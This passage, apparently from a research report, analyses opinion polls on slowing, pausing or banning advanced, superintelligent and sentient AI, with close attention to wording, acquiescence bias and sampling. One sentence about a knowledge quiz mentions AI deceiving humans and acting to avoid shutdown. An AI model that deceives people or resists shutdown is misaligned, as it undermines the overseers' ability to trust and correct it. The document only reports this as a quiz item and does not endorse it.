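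Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. Regulating AI like software, which faces fairly light rules, ranked above the pause. If both had at least 64% support, at least 28% of respondents supported both. For some people, supporting a pause apparently means little more than wanting caution.

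The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, made people choose instead. Its poll of 1,007 likely voters, on June 10 and 11, 2026, used opt-in web panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute ran the survey itself, and the title of the resulting report, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives a fair idea of its sympathies. Voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

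| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would forbid systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the same voters were given each alternative, 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Both figures are valid measures of support, but a campaigner on either side could quote only one. For most voters, a ban seems to be a second choice that they would take if the only alternative were no regulation.

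Yet 82% of these voters also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% must have held both views (82 + 66 − 100). The two views can be compatible, because the ban would cover every system more powerful than today's, including many that are nowhere near smarter than humans. The standards would also require companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter could reasonably see them as a way to enforce the same condition. Acquiescence bias may also have raised the 82%, since that question, unlike the choices in the table, asked people to agree or disagree with a statement.

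A third poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. The site does not name a sponsor for the poll.

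That leaves about 7% without an opinion on a bill that was roughly a week old, so most respondents were probably reacting to the description they had just read. The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% does not measure support for the ban alone.

The evidence for majority support is therefore strongest for a rule requiring companies to show that they can control superintelligence before they build it. Support for a permanent ban is much less certain. The Future of Life Institute's poll offered that option separately, and 30% of respondents supported it.

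### Support for developing AI

Some surveys seem to contradict these findings. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 and found that 41% supported the development of AI while 22% opposed it. The sociologist Jason Jones has also found more support than opposition in repeated surveys of Americans.

However, whether AI should be developed is a different question from how fast it should be developed. Someone can want new medicines and still want years of clinical trials before doctors prescribe them. Zhang and Dafoe's results are consistent with this, because 82% of their respondents agreed that robots and AI need careful management. At least 23% of respondents (41 + 82 − 100) must have both supported development and wanted careful management, which is more than half of the supporters.

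The Future of Life Institute's poll shows the same combination more clearly. Of its respondents, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 56% must have held both views. About two-thirds thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Many people evidently see strong reasons on both sides, which would make slowing AI without stopping it a fairly natural position.

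Support for developing AI also depends on how advanced the AI is. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 56% would forbid the development of expert-level AI and 64% would forbid that of superhuman AI, in both cases at least until someone confirmed that it was safe. Respondents asked only about "AI" may be thinking of translation software or medical scans.

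More recent polls still find little support for the idea that creating AI is wrong in itself. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of these, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

Recent polls show little general goodwill toward AI, though. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 26% had a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only 34% thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Research published by the Foundation for American Innovation found a more even split, with 42% of voters expecting AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. The two kinds of answer are compatible, but the net support of 2018 may no longer exist.

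### Party, sex and age

Democrats are usually more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies widely between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov had found only a five-point gap around the start of June, with Democrats at 71%, Republicans at 66% and independents at 59%.

The two polls used different samples and slightly different questions, which could explain much of this. Some Republicans may also have followed the lead of President Trump, who Ortutay and Sanders note has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Even so, a majority of Republicans in both polls thought AI was moving too fast.

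The parties differ less when pollsters ask about control. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans would forbid smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. The Sanders and Casar proposal had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, a small gap for a bill from two progressives. More Republicans than Democrats supported measures that sounded related to national security, such as export controls on AI (72% to 61%).

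Women are consistently more cautious than men. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Fox News found women more likely to think AI was moving too fast. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, men made up 66% of the small group who wanted superhuman AI developed under current conditions.

Polls differ on whether older or younger people are more wary of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share more concerned than excited rose from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, older people were also overrepresented among those who wanted to restrict superhuman AI. But Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among under-30s than among people aged 60 and over. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey summarized by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI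 did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 53% of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

The samples may explain part of this. AP-NORC and Gallup use probability panels, and both found young people more negative. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, where careless answers from young people are a known problem. But the question asked must matter too, because Fox News polls found both patterns within about a month. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose careful development over racing China. In January, they were less likely to think the use of AI was moving too fast. Young people may expect AI to harm them, perhaps by taking their first jobs, without being especially bothered by how quickly people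 around them adopt it.

Familiarity with AI has a similarly mixed effect. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 46% of non-users, but just 23% of heavy users expected a positive one. Bryson Gillette found that 72% of people who scored well on a quiz about current AI would forbid superhuman AI at least until someone confirmed that it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers.

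The quiz results do not establish that learning about AI makes people want restrictions. The quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and people who believe those things have a reason to be cautious, whatever else they know. And respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually favorable to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it.

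### Other countries

British opinion on superintelligence looks similar to American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. An organization that wanted restrictions also paid for the question in the United States.

Worry about AI in general varies much more between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Americans are among the most worried people in the survey, so their support for a slowdown is a poor guide to public opinion elsewhere, particularly in countries keener on AI.

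More people agree with the vaguer idea that AI needs care. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of people in the European Union agreed that robots and AI need careful management, close to the 82% that Zhang and Dafoe found in the United States a year later.

### Sentience

Almost none of these polls included a question about sentience. Their descriptions of superintelligence list scientific discovery, planning and self-improvement, but not feelings. The closest question in the Future of Life Institute's poll was a quiz item on whether AI can experience genuine emotions, with "not yet" counted as the correct answer. The poll had no question about whether anyone should be allowed to build an AI that could.

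Support for slowing AI or keeping it under control is not evidence of support for banning sentient AI, because someone who wants AI kept under human control might be content with sentient AI that obeys people.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not mention the possibility that such a system might suffer or want to stay on, which could change people's answers.

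## How wording, answer format and sample change the result

Acquiescence bias could inflate the AIMS figures on bans, because some people agree with statements out of politeness or to finish a long questionnaire quickly. Researchers can measure this bias by asking the same people about a statement and its opposite.

### Agreeing with both sides

Pauketat and colleagues tested opposite wordings of a statement in the 2023 AIMS supplement. They found that 71% of respondents agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed when "oppose" replaced "support".

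The two figures add up to 108%, so at least about 8% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The overlap is approximate because each figure leaves out people who had no opinion on that statement. A few may have had a coherent view, such as favoring some rules that slow AI and opposing others. Most of them probably misread one of the statements or agreed out of habit.

The overlap could also be much larger than 8%, as these two extremes show:

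| | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with both statements | 8% | 37% |
| Consistently supported regulation | 63% | 34% |
| Consistently opposed regulation | 29% | 0% |
| Disagreed with both statements | 0% | 29% |

In both columns, consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points. The gap is the same because anyone who agreed with both statements adds equally to both totals. More people therefore favored regulation that slows AI than opposed it, however many were agreeing out of habit. Consistent supporters were a majority only if fewer than 21% of people agreed with both statements, which can be checked in the data the Sentience Institute has published.

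The simplest way to get a single corrected figure is to assume that acquiescence bias inflated both answers equally. Subtracting four points from each gives 67% in favor and 33% against. Anthis and colleagues write that substantial majorities want to slow AI down even after accounting for this bias, and on this assumption that is true for regulation.

The supplement provides less evidence about bans because it didn't include a reversed version of any ban question. If the habit of agreeing added the same four points there, removing its effect would lower support for banning sentient AI from 69.5% to about 65% of people with an opinion. The effect may be larger for bans, because people probably agree out of habit more when they have never thought about a subject, and far more people have thought about regulating AI than about banning sentient AI.

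The supplement's attention check catches people who click at random, but not those who answer "Agree" to everything. Partway through the survey, respondents reached a sentence about the history of robots that ended with an instruction to answer "Agree", and the researchers removed anyone who did not.

### Two arguments about a pause

The supplement also tested whether a different argument would change people's answers. One question described the open letter of March 2023, including its more than 1,000 signatures from technology leaders and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether respondents would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The pause had 69.1% support, compared with 69% when YouGov asked the same question in April.

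The other question gave the critics' view instead, that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". After reading it, 65.9% of respondents still supported a pause. Anthis and colleagues call this version "reversed", but both versions end by asking whether respondents support or oppose a pause, so the figure measures support for one.

Swapping the arguments therefore lowered support by about three points. This is mildly reassuring, and acquiescence bias is less of a worry here because the question named both sides. But the test was easy to pass. Both percentages cover all respondents, so the same people answered both questions, and someone who has just supported a pause may not want to contradict themselves. The critics' argument was also weak, since a six-month delay would not obviously deprive anyone of the benefits it mentioned. The argument also left out the objection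 that China might not pause. Other researchers have tested stronger counterarguments in experiments.

### Who counts in the percentage

The similar figures of 71% for regulation and 69% for a pause are shares of different groups. Regulation was one of the statements that respondents could agree or disagree with, and for these Pauketat and colleagues left out everyone who chose "no opinion". For the pause, they counted everyone, including people who were not sure.

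Excluding respondents with no opinion raises the published share who agree, unless nobody agreed. If *a* is the share of all respondents who agree and *n* is the share with no opinion, the published share is *a*/(1 − *n*).

The supplement's question about the pace of AI development shows how much this can matter. Of all respondents, 48.9% said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure gives:

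48.9 / (100 − 18.6) ≈ 60%

The same answers can therefore produce the headline "fewer than half of Americans think AI is moving too fast" or "six in ten" do.

This also helps explain why, in the supplement, 49% thought AI was moving too fast but 71% supported regulation to slow it. When both figures leave out people without a view, the share who thought AI was moving too fast is 60%, which halves the 22-point gap. The rest may come from the format, because respondents had to pick a pace from a list but only had to agree with the statement on regulation. The 60% is close to the 63% who disagreed with a statement opposing regulation. Some people may also want regulation for other reasons and not mind if it slows AI down.

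For the bans, one can work out how many people without an opinion it would take to turn a published majority into a minority of everyone asked. The answer is 1 − 50/*p*, where *p* is the published percentage:

| Ban | Published support | Majority of everyone asked, if "no opinion" is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI, main survey 2021 | 57.7% | 13% |
| Sentient AI, main survey 2023 | 61.5% | 19% |
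| Superintelligence, supplement 2023 | 62.9% | 21% |
| Sentient AI, supplement 2023 | 69.5% | 28% |

In 2021, support for a ban on sentient AI fell short of a majority of the whole sample because about 17% had no opinion. If the same share had no opinion in the main 2023 survey, about 51% of everyone asked supported the ban, too few to distinguish from an even split.

Neither way of counting is wrong. Leaving out people with no opinion makes sense for predicting a referendum, if those people would not vote. It also makes surveys with different numbers of undecided people easier to compare. But a sentence such as "69% of Americans support a ban" implies that the other 31% do not want one, when the 69% is a share of only those who gave an opinion. The summary of the paper by Anthis and colleagues reports support for bans this way, without mentioning that people with no opinion were left out.

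### The same statement in two surveys

The figures of 61.5% and 69.5% come from responses to the same statement: "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The main survey ran in April and May 2023 and the supplement from May to July, with different people recruited in the same way. The eight-point gap is about twice what chance could easily produce, so it needs another explanation.

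Anthis and colleagues suggest that the later date or the surrounding questions may explain the difference. The main survey's statements about protecting sentient AI may have led respondents to see it as a possible victim, while the supplement's questions about human extinction and control of powerful AI may have led them to see it as a threat.

The other bans fit this explanation fairly well. In the supplement, support was 5.3 points higher for banning AI-enhanced humans and 4.5 points higher for banning robot-human hybrids. Support rose most for banning sentient AI, which the main survey's protective statements were about. But the differences between these increases are small enough to be due to chance.

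Timing is harder to rule out, because AI was constantly in the news that spring. When the Sentience Institute repeated the main survey in late 2024, 66% supported the ban. That is between the two 2023 figures, so it could reflect rising concern, the gentler surrounding questions, or both. Asking a random half of one sample about the ban before anything else would show how much the other questions affect support.

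If they do account for most of the eight points, then many people form their views on banning sentient AI as they answer, using whatever they have just been thinking about, so there is no single true level of support for a ban.

### Two samples, one questionnaire

Changing the sample can affect the result as much as changing the surrounding questions. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 US adults from the usual commercial panels and 1,510 from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, and weighted both groups.

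Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the panel group and 57% on Prolific. The two groups differed by more than chance would explain on 82% of the survey's items.

Prolific's option sets quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation, but leaves other traits to chance. Some of the resulting differences were large:

| | Commercial panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
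| Household income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 22% | 36% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |

These differences may explain the disagreement about bans, in which case a statistician could correct for them. Pauketat and colleagues checked this with Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. For each trait, the method multiplies the difference between the groups by how strongly the trait predicts the answer. The sum of these results is the part of the gap that the traits explain, and the rest is unexplained.

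On the caution index, the average of the three ban items, the panel group scored 4.82 on the seven-point scale and the Prolific group scored 4.51. Differences in the groups' traits explained only 7.6% of this 0.31-point gap, or about 0.02 points. Exposure to AI would have explained 22% by itself, but other differences, including income, offset most of that. Reweighting a Prolific sample on these traits would therefore bring its score only slightly closer to the panels' score.

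The two groups must differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. One possibility is acquiescence bias, a general habit of agreeing or choosing high numbers. The panel group scored higher on all six of the survey's main indices, including perceived threat from AI, support for bans, concern for how people treat AI, and willingness to campaign on AI's behalf. People who fear AI don't necessarily want to campaign for it, so acquiescence bias might explain part of the pattern.

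That cannot be the whole explanation, though. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 41% of the Prolific group said yes, compared with 35% of the panel group. The Prolific group was also much more likely to say that no sentient AI exists yet (64%, against 45%). Perhaps its members had used chatbots more and found them less alarming. Giving both groups the pair of statements about supporting and opposing regulation would show whether one of them is more inclined to agree with everything.

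The panel figure is the better estimate for the country because that group resembles the population on more traits. But people on commercial panels also chose to join, so 66% may still be wrong. The comparison shows that two reasonable ways of finding "representative" Americans can produce results nine points apart.

### A survey without a majority for a ban

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest challenge to the AIMS results. Its May 2024 survey covered 825 US adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 AI researchers. Only 31% of the US adults agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed.

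Their definition of subjective experience required a first-person point of view, meaning there would be what philosophers call "something it is like" to be the system. It covered both perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain. This is consciousness in the broad sense, which includes more than the AIMS definition of sentience. Respondents could reread the definition by moving the cursor over the term.

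Each person rated a random seven of 14 statements, so about 383 members of the public and 264 researchers saw any one of them. The scale had five points, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, plus an "I don't know" option. In this table, "it" means AI with subjective experience:

| Statement | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
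| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% | 27% | 24% | 55% |
| Governments should encourage it | 24% | 48% | 29% | 39% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | 44% | 26% | 27% | 52% |

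Another 21% of the public chose the midpoint on the ban, and 7% did not know. The public was divided rather than firmly opposed. On a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), the average answer was −0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

Support for a ban was low even though many people were wary of the technology. Nearly half of the public disagreed that governments should encourage it, and 59% thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Most wanted regulation immediately. People could agree with both regulation and a ban, but many still did not support a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters also preferred standards to a ban on the most powerful AI, but they had to choose between the two.

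The 66% support for regulation is also ambiguous, because the statement did not specify what the regulation would do. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the support comes from concern for humans and how much from concern for AI.

The AI researchers were much less cautious than the public. They had all published at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only about 6% of those who received an invitation took part, but the invitation gave the topic only as AI, so people with strong views on consciousness had no special reason to accept. Most of the researchers worked at universities, so their answers are not a good guide to opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

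### Reversals in the same survey

Some of the statements in Dreksler and colleagues' survey are near opposites, which allows a rough check for acquiescence bias, although the survey was not designed to measure it. If people answer consistently, about as many should reject one statement as accept its opposite. The survey found that 46% disagreed that developers should try to build such AI, while 44% agreed that they should try to avoid it. Similarly, 27% agreed that developers should try to build it, and 26% disagreed that they should try to avoid it. Because these pairs match closely, habitual agreement seems to have had little effect on the answers.

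Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should implement safeguards now, but 60% agreed that they should do so "only once such systems exist or will soon exist (but not before)". Each statement was shown to a random group, but if everyone had seen both, at least 44% would have agreed with both.

Many people probably saw that the statement favored safeguards and overlooked "only" and "but not before". A few may instead have believed that such systems were about to arrive, which would make the statements compatible, but the typical member of the public put the chance that one already existed at 5% and the chance of one by 2034 at 30%.

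Acquiescence bias varies from question to question, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every poll. It seems small when a statement is short and clear and people can choose a neutral answer, but it can be very large when the statement is long and sounds responsible. This is a reason to distrust high agreement with complicated proposals, including some in the national polls on AI.

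### Explaining the gap

AIMS found 66% support for a ban in late 2024, about six months after Dreksler and colleagues found 31%. The surveys differed in at least five ways:

| | AIMS | Dreksler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A global ban on developing sentience in AI | A ban by governments on developing and deploying AI with subjective experience |
| Definition | Positive and negative experiences | Perceiving and feeling from a single point of view |
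| Answers | Six levels, agreement first, no midpoint | Five levels, disagreement first, neutral midpoint |
| Who counts | People with an opinion | Everyone who saw the statement |
| Sample | Commercial panels | Prolific |

The available figures allow a rough division of the 35-point gap. On Prolific, the AIMS statement had 57% support, so the sample may account for about nine points. Next, one can count the answers to Dreksler and colleagues in nearly the same way as AIMS, by leaving out people who were neutral or did not know. Support then becomes:

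31.3 / (31.3 + 40.7) ≈ 43%

This accounts for another 12 points. The remaining 14-point gap, between 43% and 57%, must come from the wording, the definition, the surrounding questions, the six months between the surveys, or another effect of the answer scale.

The midpoint may have had a larger effect than this calculation assumes, because people who chose it might not split evenly if they had to take a side. If they all sided with a ban, support among people who gave any answer other than "I don't know" would be (31.3 + 21.2)/93.2 ≈ 56%, almost exactly the AIMS figure on Prolific. An even split would give 45%. The midpoint could therefore explain the whole remainder only if nearly everyone who chose it would support a ban when forced to choose, which seems unlikely.

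The definition of sentience might also affect support for a ban. The AIMS definition mentions suffering and leaves out sight and hearing, so it gives people a more direct reason to support one. The broader definition would also cover a machine that sees the world but never feels good or bad, and fewer people may want to ban that.

The mention of governments seems a more promising explanation. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% of the public thought that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, ten points more than the share who wanted governments to ban it. Among people who took a side, 57% agreed with "never build", the same as the share on Prolific who supported the AIMS ban. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that some people who agree with a "global ban" in AIMS mean that nobody should build such AI, and have not considered whether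 they want a law against it. A global ban may also be easier to support than a national one, because it would apply to other countries too.

A split-sample experiment could decide between these explanations. Researchers would recruit one sample and randomly vary whether the scale has a midpoint, which of two definitions people read, and whether the proposal mentions governments, making eight versions of the question. Each comparison would still use the whole sample. For example, half of all respondents would see a midpoint and half would not, regardless of the other two variations.

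Such an experiment would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect from any one of the three changes, and about 3,100 for a 5-point effect. The researchers should report support as a share of everyone asked, because leaving out neutral answers would create an artificial difference between the versions with a midpoint and those without. Adding a reversed statement for a random half of the sample would provide the first direct measure of how much acquiescence bias inflates support for banning sentient AI.

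## Whether support lasts over time and against counterarguments

Support for a ban could be stable in three ways. The national percentage could stay level from year to year, individuals could keep giving the same answer, or people could keep their answer after hearing a good argument against it. Pollsters have collected much more evidence on the first than on the other two. That is unfortunate, because a lawmaker considering backing a ban would mostly want to know what happens to support once opponents start campaigning.

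### The national percentages since 2021

In AIMS, support for banning sentient AI rose from about 58% in 2021 to 62% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in late 2024. The table compares this with a longer series from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, which tracks how US adults feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | Support for banning sentient AI (AIMS) |
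|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 61.5% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 66% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | – |

The first rise in AIMS could easily be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.046, so if opinion had not changed, sampling alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22. The researchers also compared dozens of items, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. After they correct for this, the rise is no longer statistically significant.

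The whole rise from 2021 to 2024 is harder to dismiss because it is about eight points, and the margin of error for the difference is a little under five if roughly 17% of people had no opinion in each survey. Still, Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends. One reason for caution is that the membership of opt-in panels can change over three years in ways that weighting does not correct. The trend they published in February 2026 stops at 2024, although Pauketat mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025.

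Concern in Pew Research Center's surveys jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has barely moved since. The latest figure comes from Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Support for the ban rose by only about four points between 2021 and 2023, while concern rose by 15, but support seems to have kept rising after concern levelled off.

This counts slightly against the idea that fear of AI drives support for bans, although Bullock and colleagues found a strong link between the two among individuals. But Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Someone could be more concerned because of customer-service chatbots, without thinking that AI will harm future generations.

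Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, found a similar plateau. The share of US adults who worried at least "a fair amount" about the effects of AI rose from 28% in April 2023 to 44% by early 2025, but nearly all of the increase had come by the summer of 2024.

Support for a pause does not appear to have faded since the open letter of 2023. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% opposed one and 17% were not sure. YouGov found similar support, 69%, in April 2023. However, the two questions differ too much to measure a trend, because Verasight asked about a pause lasting until stronger regulations were in place and YouGov asked about a six-month pause.

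### Whether individuals keep their opinions

AIMS recruits new people for each wave, so it can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. If we assume for simplicity that everyone has an opinion and that the 2023 and 2024 figures are exactly right, the figures would fit a shift in which 4.5% of Americans switched from opposing the ban to supporting it and nobody else moved. At the extreme, they would also fit one in which all 38.5% who opposed the ban in 2023 switched to supporting it while 34% of the population switched the other way, meaning nearly three-quarters of people changed their answer.

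National support can even hold steady when many people have no real opinion. If 40% of people firmly support a ban, 20% firmly oppose it, and the other 40% have never thought about it and answer by coin toss, every survey will find about 60% support. Yet between any two surveys, about a fifth of the population will change their answers. Rethink Priorities worried about such "pseudo-opinions" in its 2023 polling on AI.

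*Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated survey that has questioned 11 randomly selected Prolific users every day since April 18, 2024. This is a good way to detect a national reaction to an event, but only a large one, because a month of answers comes from about 330 people and has a margin of error of more than five points. The survey also selects new respondents at random each day, so even daily polling cannot show whether individuals' support lasts.

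A rise in worry across a population does not show how many people became more worried. Rethink Priorities compared worry in 2023 and 2025 using a "probability of superiority", which is roughly how often a random person from the later survey reports more worry than a random person from the earlier one. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and the comparison with April 2023 gave 0.59. Rethink Priorities takes this to mean that about 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. That does not follow, because the calculation compares different people, not the same people over time. The result could also be 0.59 if a minority became much more worried and everyone else stayed the same.

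Comparisons between different groups are even riskier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two surveys that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Harvard undergraduates are not typical of US voters, so the difference is not evidence that public support fell.

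A panel study, which asks the same people the same question at least twice, would settle the matter. Pew could do this because its respondents belong to a standing panel, and many of them have presumably answered the question about concern more than once. Its published series gives only totals and breakdowns by group. Although the total is flat, concern is still rising among people under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*. They make up about a fifth of adults, so a ten-point rise among them would add only about two points to the national figure.

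### Reasons against a pause

In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults on Prolific about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. After adjusting the results to match the population, it found 51% in favor, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favor across three versions of a similar question. Rethink Priorities aimed for more neutral wording. It said "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000, and it added the view of other technology leaders who disagreed.

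The counterargument may explain little of the difference. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60% still supported the pause. In the AIMS supplement, replacing the signatories' warning with an argument about lost benefits lowered support for a pause by only three points. A fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents took the neutral option, and some might have backed a pause if pressed. The sample also matters, since support for the ban on sentient AI in 2024 was nine points lower on Prolific than on the commercial panels.

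These arguments were mild and only a sentence or two long. The University of Maryland instead gives people a briefing on a proposal, checked by experts from each side, and then presents what those experts consider the strongest arguments for and against. In the summer of 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults this way about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. After the arguments, 74% wanted the United States to work for such a treaty and for an international agency to enforce it. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

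This is good evidence that a ban on one kind of AI can keep public support after people hear arguments on both sides. But support fell seven points from 81% in 2024, which is more than chance would easily produce if the earlier sample was of similar size. The survey also can't measure how many people the arguments dissuaded, because no comparison group answered without them. Autonomous weapons are easier to oppose than advanced AI in general, because few people expect medical benefits from them. A general halt might delay medical research, and none of these surveys directly presented people with that tradeoff.

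### Competition with China

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. Polls that ask people to choose between caution and staying ahead of China usually find more support for caution. In 2024, TIME reported a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over racing ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the American lead.

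The wording of the first of these questions somewhat favored the careful approach. It described that approach as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who cared only about national security could have chosen it. A hostile campaign would describe the choice differently. Also, neither poll was an experiment. To learn how many people the China argument persuades, a pollster would have to show it to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone the same question.

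The argument appeals to something many Americans already value. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance, and 37% gave it a full 10. If 75% of the public wants AI developed carefully and 72% values leadership, at least 47% must want both, and those people have not yet had to choose between them.

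### Party and messenger

The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports a September 2024 poll that the institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, wrote with Dean Ball, a policy researcher skeptical of it. SB1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits. The 1,018 likely California voters polled read a short case for each side, then said whether they supported the bill. Next they said which side's arguments they agreed with more. Later, after seeing who was on each side, they said which side they agreed with.

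| Question | For the bill | Against the bill | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| Which side's arguments | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
| Which side, with names attached | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

The bill lost its majority, and its lead shrank from 37 points to 15. Part of this may come from the change of question, since people can back a bill without agreeing with its advocates. But in the last step, some Democrats seem to have changed their answer because of the supporters and opponents named. Support fell by 11 points among Democrats and stayed level among Republicans. The listed opponents included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, both prominent Democrats. The supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer.

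Confirming this would require a randomized experiment, because everyone saw the same names, along with further arguments. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey with a similar problem. Voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed, so it is unclear whether voters were responding to what was said or to who said it. To find out, researchers would have to attribute the same statement to different people.

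Party leaders have started to diverge on AI, and their supporters may be following. The Washington Times reported in May 2026 that Republicans and Democrats had viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that Democrats' favorable views had almost disappeared since. Republicans had become more favorable toward AI over the same period, under an administration keen to promote it. If that continues, national support for a slowdown could stay level while support within each party changes a lot.

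Republican support for restraining AI may already be weaker than polls with milder wording suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 41% of 1,477 Americans who liked Republicans far more than Democrats said yes when asked whether powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Some of them had just read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, which should, if anything, have increased their support for stopping it.

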